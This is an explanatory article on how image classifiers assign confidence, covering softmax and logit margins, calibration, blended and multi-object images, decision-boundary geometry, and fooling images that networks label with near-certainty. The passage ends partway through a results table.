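# How image classifiers respond to blended and unfamiliar images, and how far their confidence can be trusted

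## How a classifier turns a picture into a confidence

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that researchers use for testing, has ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). ImageNet, a much larger collection, has a thousand. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from photographs that people have labelled. A classifier also produces a probability for every class on the list, and users often act on the highest one. For instance, a hospital might send a scan to a doctor whenever the highest probability is low.

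Because the probabilities must sum to one, the classifier gives every picture an answer, whether it is a photograph of a cat, a photograph of a cat averaged with one of a dog, or a square of random static. How far to trust the probability attached to that answer depends partly on how the network computes it and partly on what the correct probability would have been, which is not always obvious.

### From pixels to a probability

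A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so the network starts from 3,072 numbers. It passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. For example, a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck, might give a photograph of a cat logits of 4, 2 and −1.

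The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Here the three powers are 54.6, 7.4 and 0.37, which add up to about 62.4, so the probabilities are 0.876 for cat, 0.118 for dog and 0.006 for truck. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines the confidence as the largest of these probabilities, which here is 0.876.

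The confidences depend only on the differences between logits. The cat and dog logits differ by 2, and this difference, called the margin, sets the odds between the two classes at e², or about 7.4 to 1. With only two classes, a margin of 2.2 gives a confidence of 0.9, 4.6 gives 0.99 and 6.9 gives 0.999.

A picture with logits of −6, −8 and −11 has low scores for every class, but the differences between them are the same as before, so the classifier again gives "cat" a confidence of 0.876. Softmax also has no output for "none of these". The closest it can come is an even split of one third each, but a picture that fitted all three classes equally well would get the same split.

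### Why training keeps widening the margin

During training, each photograph comes with a one-hot label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for one photograph is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. For the cat above, the loss is −ln 0.876, or 0.133. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the network's weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss.

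The classifier already labels the cat photograph correctly, but the loss is not zero. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability minus the label: −0.124 for cat, +0.118 for dog and +0.006 for truck. The next training step therefore tends to raise the cat logit and lower the other two. Softmax never outputs exactly 1, so this slope shrinks but never reaches zero.

There is an easy way to exploit it. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, split the list of logits into a direction and a length. Multiplying all the logits by the same number greater than one changes only the length. The top class stays where it was and the confidence rises:

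| Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Margin between cat and dog | Confidence in "cat" | Loss if "cat" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, −1 | 2 | 0.876 | 0.133 |
| 8, 4, −2 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 12, 6, −3 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Once a network classifies its training photographs correctly, it can keep lowering the loss in this way without improving any of its answers. When Wei and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, the average length of the logit vector kept growing, both for CIFAR-10 photographs and for pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes.

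*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that the growth never ends for linear classifiers, whose logits are weighted sums of the inputs, trained on data that such a classifier can separate perfectly. No finite set of weights minimizes the cross-entropy on such data. The size of the weights grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps, while their direction slowly approaches the one whose boundary leaves the widest gap between the classes.

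The proof extends to deep networks only in restricted cases, but an ordinary network behaved much as it predicts. Soudry and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. The weights in the last layer kept growing between passes 2,000 and 4,000, even though the training error was already 0%. From pass 50 to the end, the error on held-out photographs fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the loss on the same photographs more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss rose because the network became more confident in its remaining mistakes, and cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes, where test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose.

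Training with cross-entropy can make a classifier overconfident because each picture usually appears in the training set only once, with one label. Averaged over all the pictures and labels that could ever turn up, cross-entropy would be lowest only if the classifier output the true probability of each class. If the same blurred photograph appeared ten times in the training set, labelled "cat" six times and "dog" four times, the best outputs for it would be 0.6 and 0.4. When it appears once, labelled "cat", the best outputs are 1 and 0. A network with enough weights can come close to those outputs because it can fit every photograph separately.

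Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved a version of this for a two-class linear model with noisy labels and more parameters than examples. Training to the limit leaves a constant error in the probabilities, but if training stops at the right moment, the probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. The stopping point used in the proof depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in real problems.

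The near-certainty also extends to points around the training photographs. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *A Uniform Confidence Phenomenon in Deep Learning and its Implications for Calibration*, trained five types of network to zero training error on sets of 5,000 images, then sampled random points around each image. The average probability of the image's own class stayed close to 1 out to roughly 20% to 30% of the distance to the nearest training image of another class, even when the labels were random. Where classes overlap, a new picture of a dog can fall inside such a region around a training picture of a cat, and the network will then misclassify it with almost full confidence. The result may not hold for blends, because the sampled points lay in random directions, whereas a blend moves an image straight towards another one.

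### Calibration and how to measure it

It takes many predictions to tell whether a confidence of 0.9 is too high. A classifier is calibrated if, for every confidence p, a fraction p of the predictions it makes with that confidence are correct. If it makes 100 predictions at 0.9 and gets 70 right, its accuracy on them is 0.7, so it is overconfident by 0.2.

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. One sorts the predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each difference by the bin's share of all predictions:

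ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If the classifier also makes 100 predictions at 0.6 and gets 65 of them right, that bin has a gap of 0.05. The ECE over all 200 predictions is then ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.125. The classifier is overconfident in the first bin and slightly underconfident in the second, but ECE doesn't distinguish the two because it uses the absolute value of each gap.

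Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the choice of bins can influence ECE and that small test sets make it unstable. For example, ten predictions at 0.85 can never show a gap of zero, because their accuracy can only be a multiple of 0.1. A classifier can also have a low ECE without being useful. If it ignored the picture and gave each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1, it would be right a tenth of the time and therefore perfectly calibrated.

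Calibration depends on the set of images as well as the classifier, which is especially important for unusual pictures. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, half on sharp photographs and half on blurred ones. If it gets all 50 sharp photographs and 30 of the blurred ones right, its overall accuracy is 80% and its ECE is zero. Yet it is underconfident by 0.2 on the sharp photographs and overconfident by 0.2 on the blurred ones.

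For the same reason, a single answer cannot be miscalibrated. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate confident errors with two ImageNet test pictures that the network EfficientNet wrongly labelled "typewriter keyboard" at 83.14% and "stone wall" at 87.63%. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier should be wrong on about one in eight of the answers it gives with 87.63% confidence.

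Measured calibration varies between real test sets. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent networks (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older designs. On ImageNet the recent networks were underconfident, whereas Guo and colleagues had found the networks of 2017 overconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. On ImageNet-V2, a separate set of photographs for the same thousand classes, the ECE of the recent networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037 and that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The networks were the same, but their accuracy had dropped relative to their confidence, which reduced the calibration error of the underconfident networks and increased that of the overconfident ones.

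Training increases margins, but how overconfident the classifier becomes as a result varies between networks and image sets. A classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to how it will respond to a blended image.

### Four kinds of unusual picture

Calculating ECE requires a correct label for each picture, and a standard classifier is designed for pictures with exactly one correct class on its list. Pictures can fail to meet this condition in several ways.

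Each pixel in a blend is a weighted average of the pixels at the same position in two images. The first image has weight λ (lambda), called the mixing ratio, and the second has weight 1 − λ. If a pixel has brightness 200 in the cat photograph and 40 in the dog photograph, it has brightness 120 in a 50/50 blend and 160 when λ is 0.75. The result looks like a double exposure, with two transparent animals in the same place. Researchers have a practical interest in such images because a training method called mixup uses them.

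A photograph of a cat sitting beside a dog is a different case, because each pixel belongs to one thing and both labels are clearly true. Softmax still makes the scores for all classes sum to one, so an output of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog reflects the format of the answer more than any doubt about the contents.

An ambiguous image fits more than one class on the list, typically because it shows a single object unclearly. For example, a brown animal a few pixels high may be a deer or a horse. The real animal was one or the other, but the image has too little detail to tell which.

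An out-of-distribution image is unlike the images the classifier was trained on. It might be static, or it might show an object that belongs to none of the classes the classifier can choose from. If the object belongs to none of them, no answer is correct, so accuracy, and therefore calibration, doesn't have its usual meaning. Wei and colleagues believe a classifier should make no prediction for such inputs.

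An image can be both ambiguous and unfamiliar. A cat–dog blend, for example, contains evidence for two of the classifier's classes but also looks unlike any ordinary training photograph.

### Uncertainty in the image and uncertainty from missing data

That overlap matters because the two features correspond to different sources of doubt. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give 50/50 odds on both questions. They can settle the word's meaning with a dictionary, but they can't settle the next toss by studying past ones.

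Researchers call the coin's kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the dictionary's kind epistemic. In image classification, aleatoric uncertainty comes from the picture itself. If the pixels fit both a deer and a horse, another million training photographs would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing training data, as when a classifier is given a picture of an animal from an angle that no training photograph showed. Either kind can produce a softmax output of 0.5 and 0.5, so the output alone cannot distinguish them.

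The common rule of thumb that more data removes epistemic uncertainty but cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty holds only while the problem stays fixed. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, notes that measuring additional features can reduce the aleatoric part, as a sharper photograph of the deer does. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) challenges the claim about epistemic uncertainty by constructing a case in which no amount of data from the setting where the model operates reduces the uncertainty, but one observation of a different kind removes all of it.

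Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Position* (2025) considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, each giving a different answer with complete confidence. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is high if the term means disagreement between the plausible models, but close to zero if it depends on how many plausible models remain. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used for more than two quantities, including the randomness in the data, the uncertainty in a model's predictions and the amount by which new data would reduce that uncertainty.

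The distinction is still useful for pictures if we use it to ask whether a clearer image or more training images would help. Neither is quite the answer for a cat–dog blend, because no clearer version of it exists and more ordinary photographs would not make it familiar. Training on other blends would make it familiar, but someone would have to decide how to label them.

### What should a 50/50 blend get?

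One candidate for the correct confidence on a blended image is the mixing ratio, so an equal blend of a cat and a dog would get 0.5 for each class. The ratio is exact and easy to obtain, since whoever made the blend knows it. Using it assumes that evidence for a class grows in proportion to its share of the pixels, and that the two original images are equally easy to recognize. If a white cat on a black background is blended equally with a grey dog in fog, the cat may be easier to recognize.

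Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, tested the assumption by showing 81 people blends of CIFAR-10 images, naming the two classes and asking for the ratio. For 50/50 blends, the typical estimate was near one half, but estimates for some images were far from it. People put one bird–cat blend at 0.99 bird and one automobile–bird blend at 0.87 automobile. The mixing ratio therefore seems to be a fair standard on average but a poor one for some individual blends.

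Another possible target is the share of human votes for each class. If 30 of 50 people call a picture a cat and 20 call it a dog, the target is 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 such judgments on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 50 for each. They argue that cross-entropy would ideally recover the true probability of each class. A one-hot label estimates these probabilities well only if every other class has probability zero, and people's disagreements show that this is false for some images. The true probabilities can't be observed directly, so human judgments are the best available substitute.

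This assumes that votes differ because of the picture, not because some people clicked carelessly. Votes also vary by chance, and with 50 voters an even split has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Participants had to choose one of ten labels and could not answer "both" or "neither", which are natural answers to a blend. A 50/50 result could therefore mean that everyone was torn, or that half were sure they saw a cat and half were sure they saw a dog. For a blurred photograph, vote shares can conflict with calibration, because most people may vote "cat" when the photograph shows a dog.

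A classifier can also refuse to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes classifiers with an extra output for this. It distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the classifier cannot tell the classes apart in that region of the input space, from novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike the training data. A classifier could reject a cat–dog blend for either reason.

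Whether a classifier should answer or refuse depends on the penalties for wrong answers and refusals. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a refusal has a penalty of c, which someone has to choose. Answering with confidence p then has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so refusing is better whenever p is below 1 − c. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of threshold rule to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. If c is 0.3, the threshold is 0.7, so the classifier should answer for the cat photograph at 0.876 and refuse for a blend at 0.5. If c is 0.6, the threshold drops to 0.4, and the classifier should answer for the blend too.

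The rule also depends on the probabilities being reliable. If a classifier assigns the blend a 0.98 probability of being a cat, the answer passes the threshold and is not refused. A separate filter can avoid this problem by comparing the picture with the training data and ignoring the classifier's confidence, though Hendrickx and colleagues note that such filters are typically useful only for rejecting unfamiliar pictures.

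Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues instead use conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. In a two-class problem, a set with both labels signals ambiguity and an empty set signals novelty. For a blend, "cat and dog" might be the most natural output of any of these schemes. But the guarantee requires that new pictures come from the same source as the earlier ones, and a blend does not if the earlier ones were all ordinary photographs.

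## What a standard classifier does with a blend of two classes

A classifier's confidence in a blend depends on how its logits change as one photograph fades into the other. Lowering the mixing ratio λ from 1 to 0 in small steps produces a series of blends from a photograph of a cat, say, to one of a dog. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and the blends lie on the straight line between the two photographs.

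### The margin along a straight path

In a linear classifier, where each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, the logits of a blend are the same blend of the two photographs' logits. Suppose there are only two classes, and the margin (cat logit minus dog logit) is +10 for the cat photograph and −10 for the dog photograph. The margin of a blend is then

10λ − 10(1 − λ) = 20λ − 10

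and softmax turns it into a "cat" probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−margin)):

| Share of the cat photograph (λ) | Margin | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0.982 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | −2 | 0.119 |
| 0.3 | −4 | 0.018 |

The margin falls steadily, but most of the change in probability happens near the middle. The confidence exceeds 0.9 on 78% of the path and is lower only while λ is between about 0.39 and 0.61, where the margin is between −2.2 and +2.2. If the mixing ratio is the right target, the classifier is overconfident by 0.28 on the 70/30 blend.

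The confidence would exceed 0.9 on 56% of the path if the margins at the ends were +5 and −5, and on 89% if they were +20 and −20. Training that keeps enlarging the logits therefore makes the switch from cat to dog more abrupt, even if the decision boundary does not move.

The boundary doesn't have to be halfway along the path. If the margin is +10 for the cat photograph and −5 for the dog photograph, it reaches zero when λ is one third. The 50/50 blend then has a margin of 2.5, and the classifier labels it a cat with a confidence of 0.92.

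A third class can also win in the middle. Suppose the cat logit falls from 10 to 0 along the path, the dog logit rises from 0 to 10, and the frog logit stays at 6. At each end, the correct class has a confidence of 0.98. At the midpoint, the cat and dog logits are both 5, so "frog" wins with a probability of 0.58. Frog wins here because it has the second-highest logit at both ends, and blending the photographs lowers the top logit from each end but not the frog logit.

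If a linear classifier gives "cat" the highest logit for each of two images, it also does so for every blend of them. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, because they apply nonlinear functions between their weighted sums. Their margins can bend, level off or reverse as the blend shifts from one image to the other.

### Measured paths in real networks

In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) trained a 12-layer network to separate CIFAR-10 ships from airplanes, then plotted its softmax output along lines between images. In most cases, both images were far from the decision boundary and the line crossed it once. A few lines crossed it several times, more often between test images than between training images. The network was only 84% accurate, and its input was 200 numbers summarizing each image rather than the pixels, so single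 crossings may be more or less common in stronger networks.

In *RegMixup* (2022), Pinto, Yang and colleagues tested a network with 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They picked 1,000 pairs of images from different classes and made 20 evenly spaced blends of each pair. For every blend, they computed the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities p, which is minus the sum of p × ln p over the classes. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 0.69 when two classes share it equally. The entropy was low at every mixing ratio, which they interpret as overconfidence.

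Each path may still have had a short uncertain stretch. In the idealized case above, only four of the 20 blends would have a confidence below 0.9. If the boundary lies at a different mixing ratio for each pair, those blends are scattered across the whole range, with few at any one ratio. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) instead plots the entropy for a single pair of images, and the entropy rises wherever the class becomes ambiguous.

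Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020) introduced boundary thickness, a measure of the width of the uncertain stretch, in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*. It is the length of the part of a line segment where the difference between two class probabilities stays within a chosen range. They used 0 to 0.75, which would cover just under 10% of the idealized path. They prove that a linear classifier's boundary thickness is inversely proportional to the size of its weights, so doubling every weight halves the thickness.

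Yang and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 networks agree with the idea that training sharpens the boundary. The boundary became thinner each time they reduced the size of the training steps. It was thicker with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, than without it, and thicker still with mixup. But they measured from photographs towards adversarial examples, which are photographs with small changes optimized to alter the classifier's answer, so the thickness between two ordinary photographs could be different.

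### When a blend gets a third label

Even when entropy on a blend is low, the predicted class may be neither of the original two. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), who proposed training on blends in *mixup*, blended random pairs of CIFAR-10 training images and counted a "miss" whenever the network predicted neither source class. A network with standard training missed more often than one trained with mixup.

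Some of these answers are reasonable. According to *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), a blend of a handwritten 5 and a handwritten 2 can look like an 8. A label based on the mixing ratio would give "8" a probability of zero, although a person might choose it. The risk of a third label seems to grow with the distance between the two images. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) argues that a blend of two distant images is less likely to fall near real examples of either class, and reports that models' labels for such blends are more uncertain.

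Other classes can appear even between two images of the same class, which cannot happen with a linear classifier. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary drew the line between every pair of correctly classified ships in their test set, and 11% of the lines left the "ship" region. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) found that a random blend of two ImageNet pictures with the same predicted label kept that label about 80% of the time. Blends of five or more pictures usually lost it. One straight path between two pictures of the same class crossed the regions of four other classes. *Neural Expansion* (2026) shows that some paths between handwritten sixes also cross other classes in a small network, though the paths between some other pairs stay in the "six" region.

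So a blend of two images with the same label can be given a different one. When the two images belong to different classes, some answers that match neither class may also result from the irregular shape of the network's regions and have little to do with how the blend looks.

### Mapping the regions between three images

A single path shows little of that shape. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, mapped whole areas. They picked three CIFAR-10 images at random, which together define a plane where every point is also an image. They ran a grid of these images through the network and coloured each point by the winning class. The edges of the triangle between the three images are the two-image paths described above, and the points inside it are blends of all three. The maps also extend slightly past the triangle, where at least one image has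 a negative weight.

To see how far the maps depend on chance, they trained each type of network several times from different random starting weights. They then measured how often two runs gave the same answer, using 2,500 points on each of 500 planes. The table shows the results for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, a common form of gradient descent that uses a small batch of images at each step:

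| Network | Agreement between runs on the planes | Accuracy on test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Vision Transformer (ViT) | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Two ResNet-18 runs that are each right on 95.3% of the test photographs can disagree on at most 9.4% of them, but on the planes they disagreed at about one point in six. The training data largely determine the answers on photographs, while the answer to a blend depends more on the random start. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) also measures how often two runs disagree, but only on the data themselves, so it would miss disagreements that occur only at points between images.

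The type of network mattered too. ResNet, VGG and other convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, had similar maps. On the map built from images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, the Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer had a region labelled "automobile" in every run, though none of the three images showed one. The convolutional networks had no such region. Two standard classifiers can therefore label the same blend differently. Some of the difference may come from accuracy, since the Vision Transformer was small and got a quarter of the test photographs wrong.

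Maps from wider convolutional networks, which have more filters per layer, agreed more closely between training runs. Somepalli and colleagues then gave 20% of the training images random wrong labels and trained ResNet-18 at many widths. When the network was only just wide enough to fit most of its training set, its maps broke up into many small regions that changed from run to run. Much wider networks also fitted the wrong labels, but their regions were smooth again, so fitting those labels did not require small, broken-up regions. Somepalli and colleagues attribute the fragmentation to instability in training.

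### What a flat slice cannot show

These maps show a two-dimensional slice of a space with 3,072 dimensions, so two separate patches of the same colour may be connected outside the slice. Fawzi and colleagues looked for such connections on ImageNet. They started with the straight path between two images that had the same predicted label. If the midpoint image had a different label, they changed that image by the smallest amount that restored the original label, then repeated the procedure on each half of the path. They found a connecting path for all 1,000 pairs of photographs they tried, and it was usually close to straight.

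A patch of another class inside a region can be just as misleading. It looks like a hole on a slice, but it may be the cross-section of something like a ball, which a curved surface could pass over. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for such surfaces in six ImageNet classifiers. For each classifier, they took 1,000 sets of four images with the same predicted label, joined each set into a loop that stayed within the class, and tried to fill the loop with a surface that also stayed within the class.

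The first surface tried was always made of plain blends of the four images. It kept the label throughout in only 6.5% of cases for DenseNet-121 and 41.5% for Swin-T, with the other four classifiers in between. After the method moved the points that had lost the label, it could fill all 6,000 loops. The method checks labels only at sampled points, so it could miss very small holes, but it did detect a hole deliberately built into an artificial region. The class regions of these classifiers seem to be connected and largely free of holes, although blends of images from the same region often fall outside it.

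Slices through photographs can also make the boundary look farther away than it is. A map drawn through three photographs can show each one deep inside its own region, even when the boundary is close in other directions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the nearest boundary around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then repeated the search at right angles to the directions already found, up to 50 directions. In a normally trained network, the changes needed to cross the boundary remained hard to see in all 50, and the boundary was also close in most of the directions between them.

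Blending moves an image in a direction to which the network is fairly insensitive. Fawzi and colleagues collected 200 directions in which the boundaries of a CIFAR-10 network curve most, and to which its answers are most sensitive. They measured how much of a change lies along those directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure was 0.64 for adversarial changes, 0.25 for random noise and 0.10 for the difference between two photographs. Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundary curves less where it separates two test images than where it separates an image from an adversarial example. A confident answer along most of a blend path is therefore weak evidence that the answer would survive small changes of other kinds.

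A classifier can also stay confident in a photograph's original class as the image moves towards another class, even where a path between photographs of the two classes would cross a boundary. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) changes a photograph step by step towards an image of another class while keeping the network confident in the original class. On the straight path from the photograph to the resulting input, confidence in that class stayed close to 1.0.

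### Two objects in one picture

A blend of a cat and a dog is artificial, but photographs often contain both animals side by side. People can also make a collage by pasting part of one picture into another. *Extracurricular Learning* (Pouransari, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2020) describes CutMix, a training method that replaces a rectangular block of one image with the same block from another and mixes the labels. Unlike a blend, a collage leaves every pixel intact, so both objects may be clear. The share of the area each image fills doesn't reliably indicate what the picture shows, since a small block can contain a dog's whole face.

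In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) compared how units inside VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, respond to single objects and to two or three objects shown together. In a late layer, the response to two objects was 0.60 times the sum of the responses to each object alone, where adding the responses would give 1 and averaging them would give 0.5. For three objects it was 0.42 times the sum, where averaging would give 0.33.

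If the logits behaved the same way, a photograph of a cat beside a dog would get roughly the average of the logits for each animal alone, much as a 50/50 blend does in the linear case. A slightly more prominent cat could then push the margin to 2 and the confidence in "cat" to 0.88, even with the dog in full view. This is an extrapolation, because Jacob and colleagues measured units inside the network, not its confidence on such pictures.

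An object's surroundings also affect how the network classifies it. In the same study, VGG-16's accuracy dropped by 27% when an object appeared in an unsuitable setting, such as a hatchet in a supermarket. People's accuracy dropped by 13% to 14% in two earlier experiments. An object pasted into a collage usually has unsuitable surroundings, so the network may miss it for that reason alone.

### Why softmax makes classes compete

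Softmax cannot give both "cat" and "dog" a high probability, because a rise in one class has to come out of the others. An alternative is to apply a separate sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−logit)), to each logit. Each output then answers its own yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a cat in the picture, and the outputs need not sum to one. The following logits are invented to show the difference:

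| Picture | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Softmax | Separate sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear cat and a clear dog | 5, 5, −5 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 |
| One blurred animal, cat or dog | 0, 0, −5 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.01 |
| None of the three | −5, −5, −5 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |

Softmax gives the same output for the first two pictures, although one contains two clearly identifiable objects and the other a single object whose class is uncertain. The sigmoids give different outputs for the two pictures and can also give low scores to all three classes.

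However, replacing the softmax in a trained classifier with sigmoids is not enough. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so standard training does not constrain their overall level. Because sigmoid outputs depend on that level, the network needs training with a separate loss for each class.

Sigmoids do not remove the steep change along a blend path either. If the cat logit falls linearly from +5 to −5 while the dog logit rises from −5 to +5, a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets 0.88 for cat and 0.12 for dog. The cat score is less extreme than the 0.98 from softmax, but the change will become steeper if training enlarges the logits.

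### Training with one label per picture

Separate outputs also need labels that cover every visible object. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog but is labelled only "cat", the target for "dog" is 0, and each training step on that photograph lowers the dog logit. ImageNet has this problem because it gives each photograph one label, even when several objects from its list are in view. A classifier that names one of the other objects is marked wrong, and if it was confident, the answer also adds to its measured overconfidence. If the labels covered every visible object, the same answers would count as correct.

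Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, argue that single labels make a classifier less stable. Part of their argument is that any classifier that answers "cat" at one end of a continuous path of images and "dog" at the other must switch somewhere in between, so two almost identical pictures on either side get different answers. They consider this harmless if the unstable region is small and the classifier is suitably uncertain there.

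Giving each picture only one label can create such a switch where the pictures don't justify one. One annotator might label a photograph of a cat with a dog "cat", and another might label a similar photograph "dog". A network that fits both labels has to place a boundary between the two photographs, although the same description is correct for both. Turnbull and Čevora therefore recommend deciding on the full list of labels first and then marking every label that applies to each picture.

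They present no experiment, so it is unclear how much of the instability in real classifiers comes from missing labels. Missing labels cannot explain all of it, since the linear classifier above switches abruptly between two photographs that each have exactly one correct label. Even with complete labels, annotators would still have to decide whether a half-transparent cat counts as a cat before they could set the target for a blend.

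## Confidence on images far from the training data

Unlike blends, most possible images do not lie between two photographs. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image were chosen at random, the result would almost certainly look like static. Ordinary training never includes such images in the loss, so it does not directly limit the classifier's confidence on them.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network would confidently assign to a chosen class. They tested LeNet, a small network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and AlexNet, trained on ImageNet. Most of the images they found looked like static or abstract patterns, though they had hoped for recognizable ones. The networks labelled many of these patterns with 99.99% confidence.

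The main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which improves images by trial and error. It stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step, it picks a stored image, changes it at random and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the stored image for any class in which it scores higher. The algorithm needs only the network's output probabilities.

Nguyen and colleagues represented the images in two ways. In the direct version, each pixel value starts as random noise and changes independently, so the images still look much like television static. In the indirect version, a small function computes each pixel's colour from its position, which often produces symmetrical and repeated patterns.

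| Network | Type of image | Rounds of evolution | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Even among images of static, the search found some that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence, covering 45 of the thousand classes. A third method, gradient ascent, starts near the average ImageNet picture and repeatedly changes all the pixels in the direction that raises the probability of the chosen class. It also reached 99.99% confidence, again with mostly unrecognizable images.

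The patterns shared features with their assigned classes. The "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. Many images repeated such a detail many times, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly. An image can score highly if it has features that separate its class from the other 999, even if those features don't form an object. People would not recognize the class in these images without being told what it was.

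Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier divides the space of all images among its classes. The region labelled "starfish" can be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy, so an image deep inside the region can get high confidence without being near any photograph.

The search did worst on cats and dogs, which make up many of ImageNet's classes. One possible reason is that the network had more training pictures of these animals. Another is that any pattern raising the logit for one breed of spaniel also raises the logits for similar breeds, so softmax splits the probability among them.

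Different networks shared some of the features. When Nguyen and colleagues trained AlexNet twice from different random starting weights, the two networks gave the same label to 64% of the images evolved on either one. But both were at least 99% confident in that label for only 6% of the images, so the extreme confidence usually depended on the particular network.

### Do later classifiers still behave this way?

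Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the two evolutionary searches on AlexNet and on two later networks, ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer ViT-B/16. They also introduced a simpler search. It starts with a black image, gives one randomly chosen pixel a random value in one colour channel, and keeps the change only if the confidence in the target class rises. The table shows the median confidence over the thousand ImageNet classes when each search could test 50,000 images per class:

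| Network | Static | Patterns | A few pixels on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.9% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.5% | 81.8% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.5% | 92.4% | 99.6% |

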